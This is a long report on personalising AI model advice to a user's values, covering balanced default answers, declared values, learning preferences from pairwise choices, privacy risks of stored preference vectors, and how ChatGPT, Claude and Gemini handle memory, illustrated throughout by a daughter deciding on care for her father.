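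Another risk is false balance, which Sorensen and colleagues warn against. Balancing values but not facts prevents the worst form, in which an answer presents a real danger as one side of a debate. Some people will still object to balance on questions of value. One participant in the approval study wrote that there were "not two sides" to school vouchers. Such reactions were uncommon. Stray and colleagues found strong dislike in 4% of ratings of balanced answers, compared with 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided ones. Participants also complained that cost-benefit analysis of moral problems was dehumanising. An answer to Samira that listed only fees and hours could seem neutral to its designer and still treat her sense of duty as irrelevant.

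The default may also reflect somebody's taste, often the majority's. Four of the five default models in the table pleased liberals more than conservatives. In the coverage study, larger groups felt slightly better represented, but the models did not simply follow the majority. Satisfying only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52 on the weighted measure, and seven of the eight models scored lower. Even an answer with good coverage must put one view first. A builder can randomize the order and check that the wording is equally warm towards each view.

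### When a question is worth the interruption

Asking a question before answering takes up a turn and some of the user's patience. It is worth doing if her reply would improve on the answer given to everyone by enough to justify that. In the approval study, the improvement would average only about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and part of that comes from the pleasure of being agreed with, which an assistant should not pursue. The assistant should therefore answer most questions first and put any question of its own at the end, where the user can ignore it. Even closing offers can become tiresome. In March 2026 OpenAI updated a model to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…".

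The assistant has more reason to ask first when it can produce only one version. If Samira wants a letter proposing a plan to her brothers, it can't recommend both care at home and a move, so the assistant needs to know which she favours. The same applies when it acts for her, for example by paying a deposit to a care home. OpenAI tells its models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask where appropriate.

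One question about Samira's priorities is a better use of her patience than several about who she is, because one relevant answer about a person's values can be more informative than a full demographic description. The RAISE system made advice safer with a few well-chosen questions, though these concerned users' circumstances more than their values. The assistant should not ask anything if every plausible reply would lead to the same advice.

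### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI gives each of its rules a level of authority. Contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history can override guidelines, which cover matters such as tone. The rule that the model should take an objective point of view is at a higher level, and the company promises that personalisation in ChatGPT will never override anything above a guideline. In its 2026 explanation, OpenAI says that only explicit instructions can change the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

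Under these rules, a model could use a guess about Samira's religion to make its answer warmer or more formal, but not to leave out the case for a care home. The rules are less clear about emphasis. They forbid a model from selectively emphasising some viewpoints to pursue its own agenda, but a model that puts family duty first because of a guess about the user is not obviously doing that.

These details come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026, the second time partly to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. OpenAI mentions no change to the default viewpoint in its summaries of the two updates, although it refers to minor edits in both.

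OpenAI also tells its models to give views attention in proportion to how widely they are accepted and how well evidence supports them. This helps prevent false balance, but on a question of value it gives a minority view less room simply because fewer people hold it. The coverage score instead counts every view equally. For conditional advice, equal room seems fairer, since Samira needs as much practical help as a user who holds the more common view.

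Other developers state similar aims. Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote Meta's goal that Llama should articulate both sides of a contentious issue and not favour some views over others. Meta reported less political lean in Llama 4 than in Llama 3.3, yet the newer model covered slightly fewer views, so reducing political lean does not by itself improve coverage. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all test their models for political bias, but Stray and colleagues object that these tests cover only the American left and right, do not use human ratings, and lack rigorous definitions of terms such as "balance".

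A company that builds an app on one of OpenAI's models can also change OpenAI's default without the user's knowledge. For example, it may instruct the model to argue against affirmative action, and the user may never see that instruction. A user who gives the instruction herself knows why the answers have changed and can withdraw the instruction.

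## Letting users declare their values

An assistant can let a user state her values instead of inferring them from who she is. If Samira writes "I feel I ought to look after him myself", the assistant can start with care at home without inferring anything from Friday prayers, and she will know why. The builder still has to get her to state her values without asking too much of her, and make sure the model follows them.

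Declarations take several forms, which differ in effort and in what they capture.

| Form | What it costs the user | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text instructions | Working out what to write | Anything she can put into words, including values |
| Preset style | A few taps | Tone and format |
| Values questionnaire | Dozens of ratings | Her general priorities, on the same scales as everyone else's |
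| Interview by the model | From five minutes to an hour of answering | Her views on whatever the model asks about |

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer

All three assistants accept free-text instructions, and ChatGPT applies them to every chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* lists a limit of 1,500 characters on the two cheapest plans and 5,000 on the others. That is plenty for a statement of values such as "I believe families should look after their own, but tell me when that would be dangerous", which takes 88 characters.

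Claude also has account-wide instructions, and Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes others that apply only within one project. Samira could put her views on family care in the instructions for a project about her father, so they would not affect the help she gets with a job application outside it.

Gemini lets users save, edit and delete statements such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes". When Gemini uses one, it usually adds the label "Your saved info" below the answer, although Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label is sometimes wrong. Google (2026) has since extended custom instructions to Gemini in Gmail, Slides and other office apps, and describes these instructions as a way to set style, tone and formatting.

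Presets are quicker but convey little about a user's values, since a candid answer and a friendly one could both put family duty first. ChatGPT has a default personality and six others, including Candid, Efficient and Cynical. Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, describes four more controls, for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. According to OpenAI, the personality does not apply to every text that ChatGPT drafts for the user, such as an email, and a saved memory can override it. Anthropic is removing most of Claude's presets, including Concise, Explanatory and Formal, and suggests that users describe the behaviour they want in their instructions instead (*Styles are moving to skills*).

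Products can also combine users' declarations with other information. Google's *Personal Intelligence* explains that Gemini considers a user's instructions, her past chats and any Google apps she has connected, such as Gmail and Photos. The feature is optional, and Google does not yet offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, Britain or Nigeria. A user who turns it on may not know whether an answer reflects her instructions or something Gemini found in her email. She can check by selecting "Try without personalization", which Google says regenerates the answer without the personal material. ChatGPT's temporary chats allow a similar comparison because they ignore custom instructions and memories by default, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT вас не забув* (2026).

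### Being interviewed by the model

People may not know what to write in an empty box. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview them instead, a method they call generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They look for the way of asking that minimises

E[α·C(s) + β·A(f, f̂(s))]

Here, s is what the user supplies, C is the effort she spends supplying it, and A is the gap between her own decisions, f, and the model's predictions of them, f̂. The weights α and β set how much effort and accuracy count. A long questionnaire can lower A but still be a poor choice because it makes C too high.

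The experiments involved 388 people and three topics: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a program should accept. With some participants, GPT-4 spent five minutes asking open questions, asking yes-or-no questions, or inventing examples for them to judge. Other participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. Afterwards, the participants and the model separately decided a set of new cases.

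Interviews improved the predictions on all three subjects compared with knowing nothing about the person, but on email addresses the improvement was significant only for the interviews that used invented examples. Interviews also beat written paragraphs in most comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on every subject, but the moral test had too few participants to rule out chance. People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and Li and colleagues saw no sign that the interviews had changed anyone's opinions.

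A longer interview is not necessarily more informative. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The model asked ten open questions on broad psychological subjects, then three to five follow-ups based on the person's replies. Each participant then answered 25 questions about everyday dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict the answers.

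| What GPT-5 received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |

Always guessing the other participants' most common answer would have scored 40.7%. Tailored follow-ups did not reliably help either. Among the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, accuracy was 40.2% with the tailored questions and 39.4% with the fixed ones.

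To find out why, Su and colleagues had another model examine the wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas. In 85% of cases, that model found nothing in the transcript that favored the person's choice over the alternatives. The interviews did contain information about personality, since they helped GPT-5 identify people's self-reported personality types. But knowing that someone is conscientious does not settle whether she would break a promise to help a friend.

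The two studies' results probably differ because GATE asked people about the same subject the model later had to predict, while the other study collected life stories in hour-long interviews and then tested the model on unrelated dilemmas. Differences in their samples and measures may also contribute. This suggests that an assistant should ask Samira about her father's care rather than interview her about her life.

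### From a questionnaire to an answer

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, start from a questionnaire that psychologists already use. It measures the 19 values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include tradition, achievement and care for the people close to one. The theory arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones far apart, so an answer that strongly serves one value will usually neglect another. The method works as follows:

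1. The user reads 57 short descriptions of people and rates from 1 to 6 how much each person is like her.
2. A program averages her ratings for each value and adjusts them for her overall average. A positive score u means that the value matters more to her than her values do on average.
3. When she asks a question, a language model gives each value a relevance score r: 1 if the value is central to the question, 0.5 if it is partly relevant, and 0 if it is irrelevant.
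4. The program multiplies the two scores for each value, s = u × r, and selects the two values with the highest results. It also selects up to two relevant values with negative scores.
5. The assistant receives the names and definitions of these values, with an instruction to put the first pair ahead of the others. If no value is relevant, as in a purely factual request, the program leaves the answer alone.

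Poole and Jahanbakhsh also tried to strengthen the instruction by changing the model, using activation steering and fine-tuning. Activation steering adds numbers to the model's activations while it writes, pushing them towards the pattern found in answers that express a value. For fine-tuning, they trained a small set of extra weights for each value with direct preference optimisation, which Zhao and colleagues used to match models to a group's opinions.

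Suppose Samira has filled in the questionnaire and asks about the care home. With invented scores, the selection might look like this.

| Value | Her score | Relevance | Product | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (care for people close to her) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | Served |
| Tradition | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Served |
| Personal security | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Not used |
| Self-direction (freedom to think and act for oneself) | −0.7 | 1 | −0.7 | Played down |

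Tradition is generally her highest priority, but benevolence comes first here because the question concerns it more directly. The assistant could start with how relatives might share the nights, without needing to know her religion.

The labels don't settle how Samira's values apply to her decision. Her low score on self-direction describes how much she values her own freedom, but a model could wrongly apply it to her father and ignore what he wants. Benevolence could even favour a care home, if she thinks nurses would look after him better than tired relatives. A builder can therefore use her selection to choose what the answer covers first, but not to make the decision for her or leave out an option.

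### How well the selected values worked

To test the method, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had language models write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict. They set some aside for evaluation and combined them with 152 real value profiles, chosen for variety from a survey of 959 Americans. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the answers. A second model rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, and a third rated the reasoning from 1 to 5.

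The main measure is the rank correlation between the user's scores and the answer's ratings on the values relevant to the question. It is 1 if the answer's ratings follow the user's order of priority and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| What the model received | Agreement with the user's profile | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
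| The full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| The selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| The selected values, with activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| The selected values, with fine-tuning | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographics added almost nothing, as expected given how poorly they predict individuals' values. The selected values worked better than the full profile, although they contain less information. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model, showed the same pattern, with 0.214 for the full profile and 0.354 for the selected values.

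Much of that advantage seems to come from telling the model what to play down. In a smaller test, agreement fell from 0.363 to 0.295 when Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed the low-priority values from the instruction. That is close to the full profile's score in the main test. Asking users what matters less to them, as well as what matters most, may therefore help.

A model gave these scores, and people noticed a much smaller change. When 51 participants rated how strongly answers expressed the targeted values on a six-point scale, the selected values raised the average rating by only 0.19, from 4.44 to 4.62. The participants did not rate the fine-tuned answers this way, so it is unclear how much of the rise to 0.522 a reader would notice.

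The loss of reasoning quality, however, may be smaller than it appears in the table. When 52 people rated a sample of answers, the average fell from 4.10 without personalisation to 3.88 with the selected values and fine-tuning, while the model's ratings of the same sample fell from 3.97 to 3.41. Part of the difference may come from the model rating answers lower when they reflect values it is biased against, even though its instructions forbade this.

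The method worked least well for self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that training models to be cautious and considerate of others makes them less responsive to these values. A daughter who puts her career first could declare this and still get an answer that leans towards self-sacrifice. Declaring values may therefore be least effective for the users who need it most, those whose values conflict with the model's defaults.

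The study also did not ask users whether the personalised advice was better for them, because it aimed to match the values in an answer to a profile. The instructions required the model to recommend one side in two to four sentences without naming the values behind its choice. In a real product, the assistant should name those values so that Samira can correct it. For example, it could write "I've started with care at home because you told me that family comes first."

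### Whether reward models follow stated values

A reward model that ignores what a user has declared could teach the assistant to ignore it too. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models take a user's profile into account by giving six models a profile and two answers and asking which answer the user would prefer. Two were trained reward models, and the other four were general language models acting as judges.

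The researchers combined 18 sets of values from the World Values Survey with 16 sets of style preferences, such as short or long and warm or cold, to create 288 simulated users. They paired these users with 24 questions and varied the answers to obtain 165,888 comparisons. A full profile contained about 200 statements about values and four about style.

With the full profile, the best model chose correctly just under 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, the best accuracy was above 99%, partly because the researchers had kept only questions that GPT-4.1 answered perfectly under that condition. The gap still shows that the models had trouble finding the relevant lines in a long profile. In one example, a user had said that God was not important in her life but also held traditional views on raising children. GPT-4.1 Mini wrongly chose a religious answer for her unless it reasoned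 step by step first. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may search a profile better, but supplying only the relevant values is an easy precaution.

The models also tended to favor style over values. When one answer matched the user's values, the other matched her preferred style, and the instructions didn't rank the two, the models chose the answer with the matching style about two thirds of the time. The bias remained when Ghate and colleagues supplied four statements about each, so it wasn't due only to the profile containing many more statements about values. If Samira asks for brief answers and also says that family comes first, such a model might choose a brief answer that disregards family. Telling the models to put values ahead of style improved their choices, so a builder should state that priority explicitly.

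Without a profile, the models favoured secular answers and answers that put self-expression ahead of economic and physical security. Users with traditional values therefore depend more on the models following the values they declare. Even with a profile, the models were one or two percentage points more accurate for users with secular values.

### How declarations fail

Many people never fill in the settings. Komando writes that most people have never opened ChatGPT's style controls, though she gives no figures. People may also see little reason to answer a questionnaire. Poole and Jahanbakhsh examined 10,000 first messages from real chats and found 92 requests for personal advice, of which 23 involved a conflict of values. That is about one message in 435, although their method would have missed conflicts that arose later in a chat or in other kinds of task. It makes more sense for the assistant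 to ask one question when such a conflict comes up, then offer to save the user's answer.

Users who write something may say what they want vaguely. As Li and colleagues note, someone who says she enjoys tennis articles could want news of professional tournaments or advice on her serve. People can also misdescribe their preferences. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". The assistant can test a declaration on a concrete case before relying on it. If Samira has written that family comes first, it could ask, "Would you still want him at home if someone had to be awake with him every night?" Her reply would show what she means more clearly than the general statement.

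A user's values can also change, or new circumstances can change what those values require. Poole and Jahanbakhsh treat values as stable across situations, in line with Schwartz's theory. But even if Samira's general priorities stay the same, six months of broken sleep could change her view of what she owes her father. A system that keeps declarations should record when she made them, let her current message override them, and check with her before relying on an old one for a major decision. Limiting a declaration to one project reduces the harm it can do once it is out of date.

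A declared value may itself be sensitive, as when Samira writes that she wants to follow Islamic teaching on caring for parents. She may not expect that OpenAI uses information from custom instructions to improve its models unless the user opts out, or that ChatGPT may pass relevant parts to the developers of plug-ins she uses. Poole and Jahanbakhsh regard value profiles as sensitive personal data and would require informed consent that the user can withdraw. A builder can also reduce how much users need to disclose by inviting them to describe the answer they want instead of themselves, as in "Start with what relatives could do".

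Persuasion is the hardest failure to remedy, because anyone who obtains a user's profile can use it to influence her. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that changing the method cannot remove this risk, and recommend safeguards such as telling users when the system has tailored content to their values. Ghate and colleagues also want users to be able to inspect and delete their profiles. A company can go further by keeping profiles away from advertisers and its own sales features. A button that redoes an answer without personalisation, like Gemini's, would let Samira see whether her declaration had removed an option or only changed their order.

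## Learning a user's preferences from their choices

An assistant can also learn what a user values by showing her pairs of answers and recording which ones she prefers. If Samira keeps choosing answers that start with care by relatives, the assistant can start its next answer the same way without knowing which group she belongs to, even if she has never filled in a questionnaire or mentioned her religion.

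### How a choice reveals a preference

The usual model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but gives each user her own scores for the answers, all built from the same few features. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write the chance that user u prefers answer A to answer B as

P(u prefers A to B) = σ(wᵤ · (φ(A) − φ(B)))

Here φ(A) is a short list of numbers describing features of answer A, such as how strongly it supports family duty. The list wᵤ gives the weight the user places on each feature. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the result into a probability. The system learns the features once, from many people's choices. For a new user it only has to estimate the weights, so a few choices may be enough.

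Suppose there are two features, duty and independence, and two equally common kinds of user. Duty users have weights (2, 0) and independence users have weights (0, 2). Of two answers to the care-home question, A scores one point higher than B on duty and one point lower on independence, a difference of (1, −1). For a duty user, the gap in reward is 2, so she chooses A with probability σ(2), or 88%. For an independence user, the gap is −2, so she chooses A 12% of the time.

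If Samira chooses A, Bayes' rule gives

P(duty user | chose A) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

If she makes the same choice with a second such pair, the probability rises to 98%, but it falls to 50% if she makes the opposite choice.

The estimate rises this quickly because the example allows only two kinds of user. A daughter who cares equally about both, with weights (1, 1), would choose between these answers at random. A quarter of the time she would pick the duty answer twice, and the system would assign 98% probability to a preference she doesn't have. A model that allows any combination of weights can represent her, but it needs more choices to estimate her weights. Real answers also differ in length and tone, so Samira might have chosen A because it was shorter. She might also have chosen it because it played down the danger of leaving her father alone, so what the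 system learns from her choices should not affect the factual part of its answers.

### Five ways to learn the weights

Shenfeld and colleagues call their method PReF. Its training data must show which choices came from the same person, but an arbitrary number for each person is enough. The system then estimates a new user's weights from her choices. It picks each pair of answers to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. In one test, 15 choices between pairs picked this way matched the results of more than 40 choices between random pairs.

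*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces variational preference learning (VPL). A neural network takes a few of the user's choices and produces a range of plausible preference vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise what she likes. The reward model takes such a vector as an extra input. VPL also requires training data in which choices are grouped by user.

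*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) represents a user's taste as a point in a space of possible answers and predicts that she will prefer whichever answer is closer to that point. Each point is a mixture of a few prototypes that all users share, so PAL only has to store each user's proportions.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban et al., 2025) presents UserAlign, which learns a user's preferences from scratch for each question. It generates a pool of answers, asks the user to compare pairs, and rules out any weights that contradict her choices. This makes it fast, but a single careless choice can rule out her true weights.

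*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes P3L, a method that does not require knowing which training choices came from the same person. P3L takes the difference between the chosen and rejected option in each pair and finds the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user's choices then determine how much weight each direction gets.

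| Method | What it keeps about a user | Choices from a new user | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | A preference vector with its uncertainty | 2 to 8 in the language tests | Simulated robots and simulated readers |
| PAL | Proportions of shared prototypes | More as prototypes are added | Simulated users, real choices of summaries and images |
| PReF | One weight per feature | 10 to 20 | Simulated users and 28 volunteers |
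| UserAlign | Nothing after the question | 5 to 20 | Simulated users and 960 participants |
| P3L | One weight per direction | Any number, 30 in one test | Simulated driving and robot control |

P3L's anonymity protects only the people who supply the training data. A new user still has to answer questions, and the system still builds a vector for her. Dropping the links between training choices reduced the accuracy of predicted choices by up to about ten percentage points, though one of the six tasks showed no reduction. It affected the robots' behavior much more. In a simulated kitchen with four possible tasks, the robot carried out the user's preferred task 66% of the time with the links and 5% without them. Nobody has yet shown how large the loss would be in a chat assistant.

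### How well the methods work with real people

The most impressive results come from simulated users. With two kinds of simulated user, one preferring helpful answers and the other honest ones, VPL predicted 75% of choices correctly, while a single averaged reward model did no better than chance. But Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs of answers on which the two kinds of user agreed, which made averaging look especially bad. With four kinds of user, VPL's accuracy fell to 61%.

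Each volunteer in the PReF study compared 30 pairs of answers. The system learned from the first 15 choices, then tailored GPT-4o's answers for the rest. Volunteers preferred the tailored answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. PReF had learned its features from simulated users with different preferences on traits such as formality and length, so the result is better evidence about style than about moral values.

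PReF also beat written instructions in a test based on PRISM chats. Answers that followed participants' own instructions beat untailored ones 62% of the time, compared with 77% for PReF after five choices. Language models supplied many of the choices and also judged the answers, so the test doesn't show that choices are better than stated preferences.

UserAlign has the largest human test. Participants judged answers to a food question by their own tastes, and they preferred UserAlign's answer to the model's default 79% of the time after five comparisons and 86% after ten. A random answer from the same pool won 44% of the time. Participants may already have picked the winning answer in an earlier comparison, so the test partly measures whether they stuck to their choices. Sessions lasted about seven and a half minutes, which is long for a question about what to cook. Samira would have to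 compare pairs of long answers about dementia care, then start again with her next question.

Evidence from ordinary conversations is much weaker. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on PRISM using a small language model. The averaged reward model predicted 60.1% of choices, VPL 59.2% and PAL 60.8%. The paper's own method, which gives uncertain estimates less weight, reached 61.8%. A poorly estimated personal vector can be worse than none. On a synthetic dataset with very diverse tastes, PReF predicted 94% of choices by people in its training data but only 81% by new people, for whom the averaged model scored 91%.

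One reason may be too little data about each person, since PRISM participants averaged fewer than six conversations. Another is that people often agree, or that developers ask them to. Chen and colleagues found that different people judging the same pairs of images in one dataset agreed 94% of the time, partly because they followed the same written criteria. On real choices between summaries, increasing PAL's prototypes from one to five raised its accuracy only from 59.3% to 59.7%.

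### Which users the system has to learn from

The mixed results raise the question of when learning from individuals should work at all. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, gives a condition that depends on the variety of users' weights. Between them, the weights must cover every direction in the features that could change which answer is best. One way to see the coverage is to average the products of the weights over all users:

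G = average of w wᵀ

In the example with equal numbers of duty and independence users, G has 2 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If everybody were a duty user, the diagonal would be 4 and 0. The zero on the diagonal means that if the system misjudged which answers respect a father's independence, nobody's choices would reveal the mistake. The system would then have no basis for choosing answers for Helen when she arrived.

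Kang measures performance by regret, the total value users lose when the system gives them something other than their best answer. When the condition holds, even a simple system that always relies on its current best estimate keeps total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. When the condition fails, total regret keeps growing, at least logarithmically, for every system in a broad class. The proof assumes a fixed set of users, each with one answer that is clearly best for her. Real users may be nearly indifferent between two answers, though they would then lose little from a mistake.

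This result matters for privacy because it requires variety in what people want rather than in their backgrounds. A thousand annotators from every religion and income group would be no use for learning about independence if none of them cared about it. A builder can look for disagreement in people's choices without recording anyone's race or religion. Recruiting people from different backgrounds may help to find that disagreement, but the learner doesn't need to know those backgrounds.

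### What a preference vector reveals about a user's group

A system that never asks about religion can still store something that partly reveals it. Take the invented 60–40 split between Muslim daughters and others, with the two groups equally common. Before Samira makes any choices, the chance that she is Muslim is 50%, judging by the split alone. After two choices the system is 98% sure that she puts duty first, and that changes the estimate to

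0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 ≈ 0.60

Her vector is therefore a weak proxy for her religion. More choices about duty would hardly improve an observer's estimate, because even complete certainty about this preference leaves it at 60%. With a 90–10 split, the same two choices would raise the estimate to 89%.

A vector with more entries reveals more. Suppose it records five preferences, each split 60–40 between the groups and unrelated to each other within a group. Guessing a user's group from the majority of the five would be right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for any one preference alone. Chen and colleagues expect shared tastes to arise partly from demographics, education and culture, so real vectors probably contain several such clues. In VPL's tests, the vectors formed separate clusters for different kinds of user, although those users were simulated and differed only in their preferences.

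The closest evidence from real systems comes from recommenders, which suggest films or products. The vectors that recommenders keep for their users can leak private attributes, according to the review of earlier research in *Encoded but Exposed* (2026). One study inferred people's gender from their ratings after learning from only a few users who had disclosed theirs. An outsider who obtained an assistant's vectors might also need to know the attributes of only a few users to start guessing those of the rest.

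Another kind of attack tries to reconstruct the information a model was given. *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* (2025) reports scores of 83% to 87% for recovering user profiles from recommenders built on language models. This attack exposes facts already supplied to the system instead of inferring new ones.

These results show that such leaks are possible, but not how much a chat assistant's vector would reveal. A recommender's vectors usually come from a long record of purchases or ratings, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six features on PRISM. A builder should measure the leak with volunteers who state their own attributes. The measure should be how much better the vector predicts those attributes than the base rate does, as *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) recommends.

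### Protecting the vector, and what protection costs

The most direct protection is to keep the vector on the user's device. The company's server could send several draft answers to Samira's phone, which would choose the one that best fits her weights. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a related design in which the server drafts the text and the device adapts it, so the company never receives the user's profile. The paper also warns that a company with any form of the profile can keep probing it for more attributes without involving the user.

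This takes extra computation, and a phone can only choose among the drafts it receives or make changes that a small model can handle. The protection also weakens as the conversation continues. If Samira asks a follow-up question about the plan her phone selected, the server needs that plan to answer her, and the plan can reveal which draft she received.

Even if vectors stay on phones, learning the shared features requires many people's choices. In federated learning, each device computes how the shared model should change to fit its owner's choices and sends only that change to a server, which combines the changes from many devices. This suits methods such as PReF, because the choices on phones are already grouped by person. But the changes can reveal information about the choices behind them, and the devices have to do some of the training.

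Differential privacy limits that leak by adding randomness. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result R by at most e^ε:

P(R | data) ≤ e^ε × P(R | data with one person's entry changed)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) recommends both federated learning and differential privacy for preference data.

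In the example with Samira's choices, adding privacy makes the estimate of her preferences less accurate. Suppose her phone reports each choice truthfully 75% of the time and reverses it 25% of the time. A true report is three times as likely as a false one, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A duty user's phone would report the duty answer with probability 0.75 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.12, or 69%. One duty report would raise the estimated probability that she is a duty user from 50% to 69%, instead of to 88%, and reaching 98% would take five matching reports instead of two.

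By then the privacy losses have added up to an ε of about 5.5, which is a weak guarantee. The more basic problem is that once the assistant is 98% sure of her preference, anyone else who sees the reports can be too. Noise can make a single choice deniable, but it can't hide a preference from an assistant that is trying to learn it. Noise is more useful in training the shared features, where the system needs only patterns across many people and much of the noise averages out.

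A builder can also store less detail. Instead of exact weights, the system might record only which of a few clusters fits the user best, so that thousands of people have the same entry. How much accuracy this loses depends on how much the clusters leave out. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, using one prototype for everybody was about seven percentage points less accurate than using several. A cluster can still reveal a user's politics if it consists almost entirely of conservatives, as happened with the value profiles built from OpinionQA.

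Adding random material to what a system shows has a similar drawback. Hayder et al. (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, mixed randomly chosen films into a recommender's suggestions, which made users' gender harder to infer from the list but made the recommendations worse. Adding this kind of noise to an assistant's answers is riskier, since a random film wastes an evening at most, while random advice about a father's care could do real harm.

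Finally, the system can delete the vector after a set time. This limits what a later breach exposes and stops the system from relying on old choices after the user's values have changed. The system must then learn the weights again, which takes the user little effort if two or three choices are enough but considerable effort if it takes 20. UserAlign deletes everything after each question, so the user must repeat that effort every time.

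### Users whose tastes few others share

All these methods except UserAlign learn from a few choices by also using data from other people, so they work worst for a user whose tastes few others share. Suppose a third daughter, Ruth, cares most about keeping her job, but hardly anyone in the training data did. The system has no feature for this, so her choices between duty and independence look inconsistent, and more of those choices won't help. PAL could add a prototype for people like her, but Chen and colleagues found that each extra prototype increases the number of choices a new user has to make. With too little data per person, modelling diverse tastes can even make predictions worse.

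Methods that cope well with sparse data can work less well for a user with unusual tastes. Lee and colleagues' system fills the gaps in a new user's record with patterns common among other users, which improves average results but may pull her towards tastes she doesn't share. The system would again be treating her as a member of a group, this time one defined by taste. Privacy protections add to the problem. The noise that differential privacy requires can hide a preference that only 20 people hold while hardly affecting one that 20,000 hold, and coarse clustering will place her in a larger neighbouring group.

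Developers can also neglect such users when deciding whose choices to collect. To save money, they may ask people to choose between only some pairs of answers and have a language model predict their other choices from a profile of each person. These predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Who Should We Listen to More?* that spending a fixed budget to maximise average accuracy can leave one group with very poor data, even when the same budget could have met every group's minimum needs.

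Their remedy is to give more weight to improvements for people whose preferences the data represent badly. In tests with simulated people, they obtained true labels for 20% of the comparisons, prioritizing a chosen group and the worst-represented individuals. The average improvement in predictions was 75% to 86% of what true labels for every comparison would have achieved. Prioritizing badly represented people requires only a measure of how well the system predicts each person's choices, so a builder can do it without knowing anyone's race or religion.

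The same measure is useful once the assistant is running. If the assistant keeps failing to predict Ruth's choices, it should stop tailoring its answers to her vector, give her the conditional advice it would give a new user, and ask what else matters to her.

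## Limiting what the system stores, assumes and reveals

An assistant that relies on declared values or past choices doesn't need to know Samira's religion, but the model may still infer it when it reads about Friday prayers. To limit the consequences, a builder can restrict what enters memory, what the model assumes during a conversation, what influences the answer, and what leaves the system.

### What enters memory

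A system could store at least three facts from Samira's message: her father has dementia, he attends Friday prayers, and she works nights. The three companies whose assistants this report mostly discusses treat such facts differently.

OpenAI wrote in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, its February 2024 announcement of the feature, that it was steering ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked it to. The current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, does not include this commitment. OpenAI now warns users that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it.

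In August 2026, Anthropic tightened its rule on storing sensitive information. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude by default does not store information about health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity or similar topics. Users who opt in see a notice each time Claude saves such information. If they later turn the setting off, Claude deletes those entries.

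Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that Gemini may use sensitive information from a user's chats to personalise answers while its Memory feature is on. When Google connected Gemini to Gmail and Photos in January, Woodward's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026) said that Gemini aims to avoid "proactive assumptions about sensitive data" such as health, but will discuss such data if the user asks. The two statements are compatible because the first covers what users have said and the second covers what Gemini concludes unprompted. Woodward gives no figure for how often Gemini avoids such assumptions.

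| Assistant | Sensitive facts the user has stated | Facts it never stores | If the user deletes the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Can enter memory | None listed | A separately saved memory can remain |
| Gemini | Can shape answers while Memory is on | None listed | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise |
| Claude | Stored only if the user opts in | Government ID and financial account numbers, criminal history, immigration status | Memory entries from the chat remain |

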